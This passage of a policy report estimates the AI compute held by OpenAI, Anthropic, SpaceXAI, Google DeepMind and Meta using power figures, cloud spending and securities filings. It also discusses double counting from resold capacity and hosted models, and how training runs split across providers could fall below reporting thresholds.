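The power method depends on OpenAI's own figures and Nvidia's sales, while the spending method depends on rental prices and press reports of OpenAI's bills ($6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025). Their agreement to within 6% for 2025 is therefore fairly good evidence that neither contains a large mistake, and it also counts against the whole-facility reading of OpenAI's gigawatts. But 6% is much smaller than either method's margin of error, so some of the agreement is probably luck. For 2024, the spending method gave an estimate 32% higher. Epoch prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions, particularly about how fast spending grew within each year.

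Analysts' estimates can differ widely. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) put OpenAI at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, between Epoch's two figures. It put Anthropic at 360,000, above the whole range of Epoch's later estimate (145,000 to 298,000, with a central value of 209,000). Dean attributed much of Anthropic's total to a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that he said Amazon had recently supplied. Those chips would come to about 260,000 H100e, more than Epoch's central estimate for the whole company. But Amazon announced Project Rainier only in December 2024 and finished it the following autumn, so Dean may have counted a planned cluster as a working one.

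The evidence on Anthropic in 2025 conflicts more sharply. Based on figures in OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had nearly three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI at the end of the year, but based on press figures, it spent only 42% as much on cloud services over the year. To explain the gap, Epoch suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, that its Amazon and Google chips may be cheaper, or that the power and spending figures may cover different things.

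Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became available on 26 October 2026, helps test the first of these explanations. Companies must file this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware, the filing shows that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If the press total of $6.8 billion for 2025 is right, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half of that year, so its spending roughly doubled from each half-year to the next. An inaccurate press figure would be unlikely to fit the filing this well.

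A total for the year is therefore also a poor guide to the rate of spending in December. Anthropic must have been spending at a rate of about $12.5 billion a year by the end of the year. The same calculation from OpenAI's two annual totals gives about $25 billion, so Anthropic was spending about half as much as OpenAI. Late growth explains only part of the conflict. To have had 68% of OpenAI's compute, as Epoch's central estimates imply, Anthropic would have needed to pay about a quarter less than OpenAI per H100e-hour, which is plausible for a company that relied heavily on Trainium chips and TPUs.

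The filing allows a second estimate of Anthropic's fleet. Epoch cites rental prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for three-year contracts in August 2025. At those prices, $12.5 billion a year pays for 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e, which is somewhat below the power method's 1.19 million but within its range. This estimate would be too high if Anthropic's expense includes items other than chip rental, and too low if Anthropic pays less than the prices Epoch cites.

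### How much weight the sources can bear

Securities filings are the best public evidence of who pays whom, because companies are legally liable for false statements in them. But the filings are often vague about names. Nvidia stated in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so the company is very probably OpenAI. Nvidia did not give an amount. Companies often single out customers that account for 10% of revenue, but the word "meaningful" does not imply that threshold. Epoch's estimates are consistent with a share of about 10%, since OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were about 13% of the 13 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

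A filing can also set a limit on a customer that it does not identify. CoreWeave reported that two customers provided 45% and 20% of its revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch identifies the larger as Microsoft, because the same customer provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and Microsoft was known to be its dominant customer. It identifies the other as OpenAI. Meta, which had signed a contract worth $14.2 billion, must then have been below 10%:

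**10% × $2 billion × 4 quarters = at most $800 million a year**

The contract averages about $2.3 billion a year, so Meta was receiving at most about a third of its eventual capacity. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, that is no more than 68,000 H100e. This estimate depends on identifying the two large customers correctly. It also doesn't show who used the capacity behind the 45%, because Microsoft rents CoreWeave's chips to others. CoreWeave's second-quarter filing was more explicit, naming OpenAI and Meta as significant customers and putting the contracts OpenAI signed in 2025 at $22 billion.

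SpaceX disclosed the terms of a deal in its registration statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in a post on 20 May 2026. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed that month to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, and either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Five months later, Anthropic reported in its own filing a total of up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The parties and period are the same in both documents, but the monthly fee is two and a half times as high in the later one, probably because the companies enlarged the deal in between. An official still relying on the May document in November would have identified the supplier but had an outdated figure for the fee.

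Anthropic's filing is more informative about suppliers than anything an AI developer had published before. It lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, AMD and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, with amounts and dates. It does not give the number of chips, the split between chip types, or the capacity in gigawatts. Its figures for future commitments are easy to misuse. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported a total of at least $518 billion in September 2026, from an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion in October. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used another total. Anthropic had left the total blank in the October document. An amended version put it at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo.

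These totals mix minimum payments, maximum payments and leases, and the contracts run well into the 2030s. The most solid part is the minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft's minimum is $44.9 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Google's is $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Even these are payable only as the clouds deliver the capacity, so the formula for converting spending into chips does not apply to them. They show which clouds Anthropic will depend on but are weak evidence of how much capacity it has today.

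A company's voluntary disclosures can be more useful than its filings when they describe physical capacity, as OpenAI's power figures do. But the company chooses what to disclose and when, and does not have to define its terms. OpenAI was presenting itself as having a great deal of compute, so it had a reason to choose the most flattering definition of a gigawatt. Witnesses can be punished for lying, but their testimony can be just as imprecise. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but this was a forecast with no breakdown by supplier.

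Press reports of cloud bills have held up well so far. Epoch allows for a 20% error in either direction in the figures on Anthropic, and Anthropic's filing suggests the 2025 figure was much closer than that. The figures on OpenAI have not had a comparable test. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

The estimate for Anthropic depends most on its weakest source, a memo that OpenAI wrote to persuade investors that it was ahead. OpenAI therefore had an incentive to understate Anthropic's capacity, and it could not see Anthropic's contracts. However, other evidence points to a similar number. The campuses in Indiana and Mississippi set a minimum of about half a million H100e, and the spending in Anthropic's filing is consistent with about a million.

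### What a government could learn without a new reporting duty

An official with no special powers could do everything described so far, which would give an estimate of total compute for the five largest American developers, with a known margin of error. The ranges below are Epoch's 90% intervals for the end of 2025, as percentages of its central estimate.

| Developer | Main method | Main evidence | Range |
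|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Sites | SpaceX's statements and filings | −8% to +24% |
| OpenAI | Power | OpenAI's own power figures | −28% to +26% |
| Anthropic | Power | OpenAI's memo to investors | −29% to +45% |
| Google DeepMind | Share of parent's fleet | Chip purchases, a remark by the finance chief | −36% to +61% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Share of parent's fleet | Chip purchases, analysts' opinions | −39% to +65% |

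Delay adds a larger error than any of these. Epoch published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026. If a developer's compute grows fourfold in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in nine months. An official who treated the published estimate as current would be wrong by far more than the width of its uncertainty interval.

Filings can considerably shorten the delay before spending is disclosed, but only for companies that sell shares to the public. Anthropic's spending for the first half of 2025 became public almost 16 months after the period ended. Its spending for the first half of 2026 became public after four months, and its third-quarter results after about one. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. Once the company is listed, it will have to publish accounts every quarter. At its recent pace,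 Anthropic's spending roughly quadruples in a year, so even a figure that is four months old understates current spending by a factor of about 1.6.

Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers, and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. The company manages its compute as a single pool and does not publish how much of that 66% went to training. An official could not tell from these figures whether Anthropic had trained a particular model, or how large the run was. If all of its 1.19 million H100e had worked on one run at 40% utilisation, they would have needed about two and a half days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. Anthropic could therefore cross that threshold many times a year, but this was already clear without the estimate.

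Smaller developers' compute is harder to estimate because they can rent a great deal of it before they appear in any company's accounts. At $1.80 per chip-hour, renting 50,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, costs about $194 million. That is slightly less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so CoreWeave could have hosted such a run without having to list the customer separately. Even a customer above 10% might have been identified only by a letter. At Microsoft, Amazon or Google, the same bill would have been far too small to mention.

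## Resold capacity and models hosted by another company

The customer named in a cloud company's accounts may rent the capacity to another company or use it to sell access to another developer's model. In either case, several companies can truthfully count the same chips in their own figures, so adding those figures together overstates the total.

### Capacity that Microsoft rents and rents on

CoreWeave's accounts can be used to estimate roughly how much capacity Microsoft rents from a single neocloud. The customer that Epoch AI identifies as Microsoft provided 45% of CoreWeave's revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $3.6 billion. At $1.34 to $2 per H100e-hour, that pays for roughly 200,000 to 300,000 H100e.

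When Microsoft rents a block of chips from CoreWeave, a list of chip owners credits the block to CoreWeave, but Microsoft can also include it in the capacity it offers. If Microsoft rents some of those chips to OpenAI, they are also part of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, or of whatever OpenAI has added since. Adding up the three companies' capacity would then count those chips three times. Adding up revenue causes a similar error, because CoreWeave records Microsoft's payments and Microsoft records its customers' payments for the same machines.

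OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave directly, so an official could find that contract through CoreWeave's customer list. The list would not show any capacity that reaches OpenAI through Microsoft, so the official would have to ask Microsoft about it.

### SpaceX and the Colossus rentals

Colossus 1 holds about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwells, or 276,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI assumes SpaceXAI used all of them until May 2026. SpaceX then rented the data centre to Anthropic in a deal worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which took the terms from SpaceX's securities filing.

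The contract also covers part of Colossus 2. In the passage Willison quoted from the filing, SpaceX stated that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while giving other companies access to some of the site's capacity. Even a correct chip count for Colossus 2 therefore does not show how much compute SpaceXAI has.

Later filings support the main facts. In its accounts for the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its revenue. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg, citing one unnamed source, identified this customer as Anthropic. SpaceX's revenue that quarter was $14.58 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), so Customer B paid about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month. That is consistent with the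 customer being Anthropic, since it falls between the $1.25 billion a month in the May contract and the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay once SpaceX has delivered everything.

Anthropic reported $5 billion of short-term compute purchases in the same quarter. This may be largely the same money as SpaceX's rental income, in which case adding the two would count it twice.

The total revenue of SpaceX's AI division, about $7.6 billion for the quarter, would be a poor measure of how much compute it rents out. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the division's growth to computing leases, Grok and the purchase of the coding company Cursor.

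SpaceX has two other known tenants. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from October 2026, and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, pays $150 million a month. To avoid double counting, an analyst can start with the compute a developer's company runs, add what it rents from others, and subtract what it rents out or uses for other business.

For SpaceXAI, only a rough version of this calculation is possible. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.08 million. Google's rental works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic and Reflection pay the same price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month buys about 940,000 H100e and Reflection's fee about 46,000. SpaceXAI would be left with:

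**2.08 − 0.94 − 0.28 − 0.05 ≈ 0.8 million H100e**

The result depends on the price Anthropic paid, and the May contract helps set an upper limit on it. If the $1.25 billion a month had covered only Colossus 1, the price would have been about $6.20 per H100e-hour. Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2, so it probably paid less. At $6.20 throughout, SpaceXAI would keep about 1.1 million H100e. In both cases, counting all the chips at SpaceX's sites as its laboratory's would overstate the laboratory's compute by a factor of about two or more.

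The tenants can also change quickly. Business Today reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, Anthropic can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after non-cancellable periods that end in January and March 2027. Some of the chips could therefore have a new user by mid-2027.

### Meta as an owner and a renter

Meta owned 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and had signed several large contracts to rent more, though probably little of that capacity was running yet. The evidence is stronger for some of the published deals than for others.

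| Renter | Supplier | Reported terms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Both companies' securities filings |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month from October 2026 | Epoch AI, press reports |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion to the end of 2031 | CoreWeave's filings name Meta as a customer |
| Meta | Google | $10 billion over six years | Public reports |
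| Meta | Nebius | $3 billion over five years | Public reports |
| Meta | Oracle | $20 billion, duration unknown | Press reports without official confirmation |

If the Oracle deal also lasts six years, Meta's four contracts come to $7–8 billion a year. At the 2025 price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned. A list of chips by owner would include the ones Meta rents from Google in Google's total, although neither DeepMind nor Google's own products could use them.

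Meta also disclosed that it signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025. Epoch AI could not establish how much of this overlaps with the deals in the table, so adding the $40 billion to those deals might count some contracts twice. Meta may start selling some of its own capacity, in which case that capacity would have to be subtracted from Meta's chips, as with SpaceX.

### Four tests for a hosted model

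Businesses can buy access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Anthropic books the customer's whole payment as its own revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing expense. Anthropic also pays for the computing. In the first half of 2026, it sold about $7.8 billion through the clouds, and its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a very low base. The cloud company therefore kept about $35 of every $100 a customer paid, or slightly less if the fees include payments to other partners.

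Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models worked differently. Microsoft paid for the computing and passed 20% of the revenue to OpenAI, so OpenAI booked $20 of every $100 in sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic treats the clouds as distributors of its product, while OpenAI treated Microsoft as the main provider. Epoch AI reported in September that OpenAI no longer receives any share of this revenue, following a renegotiation with Microsoft in April 2026. An Epoch AI article from May 2026 still described OpenAI as sharing in the revenue, so the September account is probably a correction.

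There are at least four ways to decide whose compute runs a hosted model, and they give different answers. The compute can be attributed to whoever pays for it, whoever can reassign the chips, whoever owns the model running on them, or whoever receives the revenue.

| Test | Claude sold by Amazon or Google | OpenAI models sold by Microsoft before April 2026 | OpenAI models sold by Microsoft since April 2026 |
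|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the compute | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Who can reassign the chips | Unclear | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| Whose model runs | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who receives the revenue | Anthropic about 65%, the cloud company about 35% | OpenAI 20%, Microsoft 80% | Microsoft |

Whether a developer can reassign the chips matters because it could move them from serving customers to research. Epoch AI warns that developers may lack this control over chips that run their models in another company's service. But Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. This suggests that Anthropic can move capacity away from the Claude models hosted by cloud companies, though the phrase may cover only the chips it rents directly. Anthropic's contracts with those companies would settle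 whether it can.

Attributing compute to the developer of the model it runs works for Claude, but not for models that anyone can download, which cloud companies also host. Crediting Meta with every chip that runs its downloadable Llama models would count compute that Meta neither pays for nor controls.

The revenue test is the least stable. In April 2026, a new contract changed its result for OpenAI even though Microsoft could go on running the same models on the same chips. The result also depends on accounting choices. OpenAI has estimated that its own methods would have reduced Anthropic's $30 billion annualised revenue in early 2026 by about $8 billion, with no change in compute.

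### How much the choice changes the totals

Epoch AI's September estimates follow the payment test, so they include hosted Claude but probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Those chips could equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or 0.44 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI's best guess was 25% and its upper bound was 50%.

The estimate of hosted Claude's share of Anthropic's compute also fell, from about 25% in May to about 10% in September. The September figure starts from a press report that Anthropic paid the clouds $360 million in revenue shares in 2025, about half of its gross margin on sales through them. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the clouds received 20% to 40% of the revenue, and hosted sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, which is 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models.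 Hosted Claude's share of total compute is lower, at about 10%, because most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training.

Anthropic's filing supports the choice of $1 billion, though it is near the bottom of that range. If the clouds' fee was about 35% in 2025, as it seems to have been in early 2026, $360 million in fees implies sales of about $1.03 billion. The older figure of 25% is close to hosted Claude's share of inference revenue alone, so it may not have allowed for the compute Anthropic used for research.

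Hosted Claude's share of the fleet has probably risen since then. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill went to serving customers, and 48% of its revenue came through cloud providers. If a dollar of cloud sales needs as much compute as a dollar of direct sales, hosted Claude used at most about 13% of Anthropic's compute.

Treating all developers the same way changes the comparison between them. The table gives central estimates for the end of 2025 in millions of H100e. For Google DeepMind, "hosted" means the Gemini models that Google Cloud sells to businesses, which Epoch AI estimates use about 35% of the cloud half of Google's running chips.

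| Treatment of hosted models | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's main estimates | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.58 |
| Left out for all three | 1.74 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Included for all three | up to 2.18 | 1.19 | 1.58 |

In Epoch's main estimates, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI. Leaving out hosted models for both companies lowers this to 62%, and including them for both could lower it to as little as 55%. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind also grows in both cases, though leaving out Google's hosted models is somewhat unfair to DeepMind, because Google owns both the cloud business and the laboratory and can move chips between them. OpenAI cannot do the same with Microsoft's chips.

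Including Microsoft's chips also weakens the claim that the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. If new chips take three months to install, the developers' combined share at the end of 2025 would rise from 38% to about 41%. If installation takes six months, fewer chips are running at Google and Meta too, and the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million H100e. Adding Microsoft's 0.44 million would then raise their share of the 12 million running worldwide from 47% to about 50%. OpenAI's models are now available through Amazon as well, so the number of chips running them outside OpenAI's own fleet may be growing.

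### Which test fits which question

For an official who wants to know which companies have large computing capacity, the most useful test is who can reassign the chips, because capacity matters for what a company could do with it next. OpenAI cannot use Microsoft's hosting chips to train a model. Microsoft probably can, and it has its own AI laboratory, so these chips should count towards Microsoft's capacity. By the same test, Colossus 1 counts towards Anthropic's capacity for as long as the rental lasts.

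Outsiders can rarely see who controls the chips, but payments are easier to trace and often lead to the same company. The payment test also assigns the compute behind OpenAI's hosted models to Microsoft and Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If Anthropic does not control the chips behind hosted Claude, the payment test overstates Anthropic's capacity by little more than a tenth.

To find out who is training a particular model, an official needs to ask whose model the chips are producing. Chips that serve a hosted model are running one that is already trained, so even a large number of them is not evidence of a training run. If the capacity is resold through an intermediary, the chip owner's invoice may list only the intermediary, and the official has to trace the capacity to the company that started the job.

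Legal responsibility depends on the statute, but it is usually best to start by asking whose model is running. The European Union's notification duty, for instance, falls on the model's provider, so a change in how OpenAI and Microsoft divide their revenue would not by itself shift the duty from one to the other. A law could also give separate duties to the company that sells access to the model, and an official would then need to identify both companies.

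Revenue alone is not enough to answer any of these questions, but it is useful for finding relationships that companies have not announced and for checking one company's account against another's. For example, the $5 billion that SpaceX received from Customer B can be compared with the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute.

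## Developers that use several clouds at once

OpenAI and Anthropic each buy compute from at least six companies, so no supplier's accounts contain either developer's total. People often call this multi-cloud training, a phrase that covers three arrangements. A developer can give different jobs to different providers, spread one training run over several data centres of the same provider, or spread one training run over several providers. The third is the only one in which each provider has records of just part of a run.

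### Different jobs for different providers

Both companies normally use several clouds at once. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude models on Amazon's Project Rainier and serves Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its software distributes workloads among Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

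Running the same model on several clouds needs no special network, because the developer only has to copy the model once for each new version. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 160 seconds. Adapting the software to each family of chips is harder.

A developer could also do a model's main training run in one cloud and refine the model in another, since it only has to move the stored model. A rule's definition of training compute determines whether both stages count towards the same total.

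### One training run in several data centres of one provider

A developer may need more chips or electricity for a training run than any single site can offer. Developers usually spread a run across several sites with data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes different training data. The sites then exchange their calculated parameter changes, average them and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. In the standard form, the exchange happens at every training step, and a step typically takes seconds.

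For the trillion-parameter model, each exchange would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, so the chips would spend most of the run waiting. A link 100 times as fast would cut this to 1.6 seconds. Engineers can compress the data or overlap the exchange with other work, but a run like this still needs very fast dedicated fibre between the sites, which a cloud company that controls both ends can build or lease.

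Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres, and OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres using Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic may have done the same at Project Rainier, which covers several data centres, but it could have kept each training run to one site. Frontier developers publish too little to show how often they train across sites.

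Heim and colleagues consider a run spread across one provider's sites relatively easy to detect, because the provider can check its own records for every site. Resale complicates this, because part of a run in Microsoft's cloud could take place in CoreWeave's data centres, where the records would name Microsoft as the customer.

### One training run across several providers

A training run does not need a dedicated network. In 2024, developers trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet, and the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of what such methods mean for regulation. Each site works alone for many steps before combining its results with the others'. At that interval, the 160-second exchange for a trillion-parameter model would take about 7% of the time. But the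 sites' copies of the model drift apart while they work separately, which can make the averaged update less useful.

Two providers may also offer different chips, and then the faster site has to wait or take a larger share of the work. The developer must protect its model in several companies' data centers, and providers meter the data that leaves their networks and sometimes charge for it. A developer that can get enough chips from one provider has little commercial reason to take on these problems.

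The contracts, filings and press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic described so far include no confirmed frontier training run across several providers. One may still have happened, because developers seldom say where they trained a model, and training methods that need less communication are making such runs more practical.

### The current suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has no public securities filing, so the evidence on its suppliers is mostly second-hand. The table's amounts for Microsoft and Oracle come from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an unsigned newsletter post based on a ledger of compute contracts. The post also lists $248 billion in combined commitments to Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic. At least $110 billion of that is Anthropic's, so OpenAI's share is at most $138 billion.

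OpenAI's newest contracts are with TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD chips (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), and SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Epoch AI dates the Google contract to 2025 and the latest Amazon one to February 2026.

| OpenAI's supplier | Date of contract | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
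| Oracle | 2025 | about $300 billion |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion |
| Amazon | latest in February 2026 | up to about $138 billion |
| CoreWeave | 2025 | $22 billion |
| Google | 2025 | unclear |
| SB Energy | August 2026 | a campus of 10 gigawatts |
| TensorWave | November 2026 | 457 megawatts for six years |

The list may be incomplete, and its entries differ in kind. SB Energy is leasing OpenAI a campus, where another company may own the chips or run the cloud. If a cloud company on the list installs machines there, adding its capacity to the campus's 10 gigawatts would count those machines twice. The 10 gigawatts is also more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, so it is planned capacity, not working chips.

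The TensorWave contract is also for future capacity. It covers several data centres, with the first access in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Shortly before the announcement, TensorWave lost a separate deal to rent up to 650 megawatts at a campus in Texas. An official who knows a provider's name may therefore still not know which buildings to look at.

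Anthropic's filing gives firmer figures. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the ones Sean took from the amended filing. The end dates for these three, and the Broadcom figure, come from an earlier confidential draft described in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

| Anthropic's supplier | Period | Reported size |
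|---|---|---|
| Google | to 2033 | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | to 2036 | at least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | to 2033 | at least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | May 2026 to 2029 | up to $120.5 billion |
| Broadcom | five-year equipment leases | about $161.2 billion |
| CoreWeave | from April 2026 | unclear |

The filing also names AMD, Nscale and Lambda. Some of the contracts extend previously announced deals. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic has also announced "multiple gigawatts" from Google and Broadcom.

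Such lists go out of date within weeks. The draft that Reuters described in September listed $31.4 billion for Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, and both figures had risen by more than 40% by early November. They could also fall, because Anthropic can end most of the SpaceX agreement at short notice and can leave the Google, Amazon or Microsoft contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, according to AIStockWire.

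Anthropic has also begun to lease computing equipment for data centres under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which other companies provide the land, electricity and day-to-day operation. The lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, according to UA.News, and may overlap with the Broadcom leases in the table. If Anthropic uses these machines without going through a cloud company, no cloud company will have a customer record for them.

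### Converting different chips to one unit

The contracts are in dollars, gigawatts or numbers of chips, and the chips come from several families. To add the contracts up, an analyst has to convert them all to H100 equivalents (H100e).

A chip's share of a developer's compute can depend on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Trainium2 chips used 52% of Anthropic's electricity but supplied only about 46% of its computing capacity, or 545,000 of 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

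Future contracts are harder to convert to H100e because the chips are newer. If OpenAI's 457 megawatts from TensorWave are IT power, and the AMD chips deliver at least as much compute per watt as Nvidia's GB200, the contract will supply at least 550,000 H100e, about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that Amazon aims to bring 1 gigawatt of Trainium online for Anthropic in 2026, which would be about 750,000 H100e at Trainium2's efficiency and more with later versions. The full 5 gigawatts cannot be converted with confidence until it is clear which chips Amazon will install.

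### What each provider sees of a split run

The cluster of 50,000 H100s from the start of the report performs about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Suppose a developer splits that computation evenly among three providers, each with a different kind of chip, and the law requires a provider to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The table assumes 40% utilisation at every provider and converts between chips using their 8-bit speeds.

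| Provider | Chip | Chips needed | Chip-hours billed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nvidia H100 | 16,700 | 36 million | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B | Amazon Trainium2 | 25,400 | 55 million | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| C | Google TPUv7 | 7,200 | 16 million | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If a developer splits a run evenly among three cloud providers, and the run uses 50% more compute than the reporting threshold, each provider supplies only half the threshold amount and none of them reports the customer. At $1.80 per H100e-hour, each bill would be about $65 million. A developer might split its work to avoid a rule, but ordinary purchasing decisions can create the same gap.

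The gap depends on where the threshold is set. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and each of the three shares is five times that amount. Even with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, splitting a large enough run would not keep every provider below it. If fewer than ten providers share a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, at least one of them must supply more than 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues use this argument to defend a threshold slightly above the largest current models, because they expect the next generation to need about ten times as much compute. The argument does not apply to a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because none of the three shares exceeds 10²⁶.

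### What adding up the records requires

The three providers may list the same developer under different names, such as those of a parent company, a subsidiary and an intermediary that rents on its behalf. Names also change, as xAI's did after SpaceX bought it. Providers can't identify a customer from another provider's account number, so the records need a shared identifier that covers the whole corporate group. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that chip exporters collect the registration numbers, parent companies and ultimate owners of high-risk customers. Cloud companies could collect the same details. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify some of this information and that identity and business registration systems differ between countries.

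If providers report each half-year separately and the 90-day run begins on 17 May, half of the run falls before the end of June and half after, so each provider reports 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each period. Even an official who added all three reports would find only 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in either half-year, which is below the threshold. A rolling total over the previous 12 months would avoid this, as long as all providers close their accounts on the same dates.

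Provider B in the example bills three and a half times as many chip-hours as provider C for the same amount of calculation. Providers therefore need to report FLOP, or at least the chip model along with the hours. They also need to use the same number format and the same method of estimating utilisation. If one provider measures utilisation and another assumes 100%, their figures for identical work could differ by a factor of two or more.

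Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a cloud company's data leave out both other providers and machines that companies run for themselves. SpaceX's own use of Colossus 2 is one example of the latter, and Anthropic Direct could become another. The developer already knows its own total, but an official checking that figure needs an independent one, from a body that sees all the records.

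Even an exact total of a developer's rented compute gives only an upper limit on the size of any single run on rented chips. The records in the example would look much the same if the developer had trained three separate models of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or run hundreds of experiments. The limit is almost uninformative for the largest developers, which have enough compute to cross the reporting threshold many times a year. The total is most useful for a smaller developer whose rented compute is close to the threshold, since a total below it rules out a reportable run on rented chips.

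Network records could help to distinguish one run split across several clouds from unrelated jobs. Data centres that share a run have to exchange data during it, while unrelated jobs would have no reason to do so regularly. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already meter traffic in and out of their clusters. But each provider sees only its own end of the traffic, and Ansari notes that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a developer splits the work between several providers.

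### Proposals for sharing information

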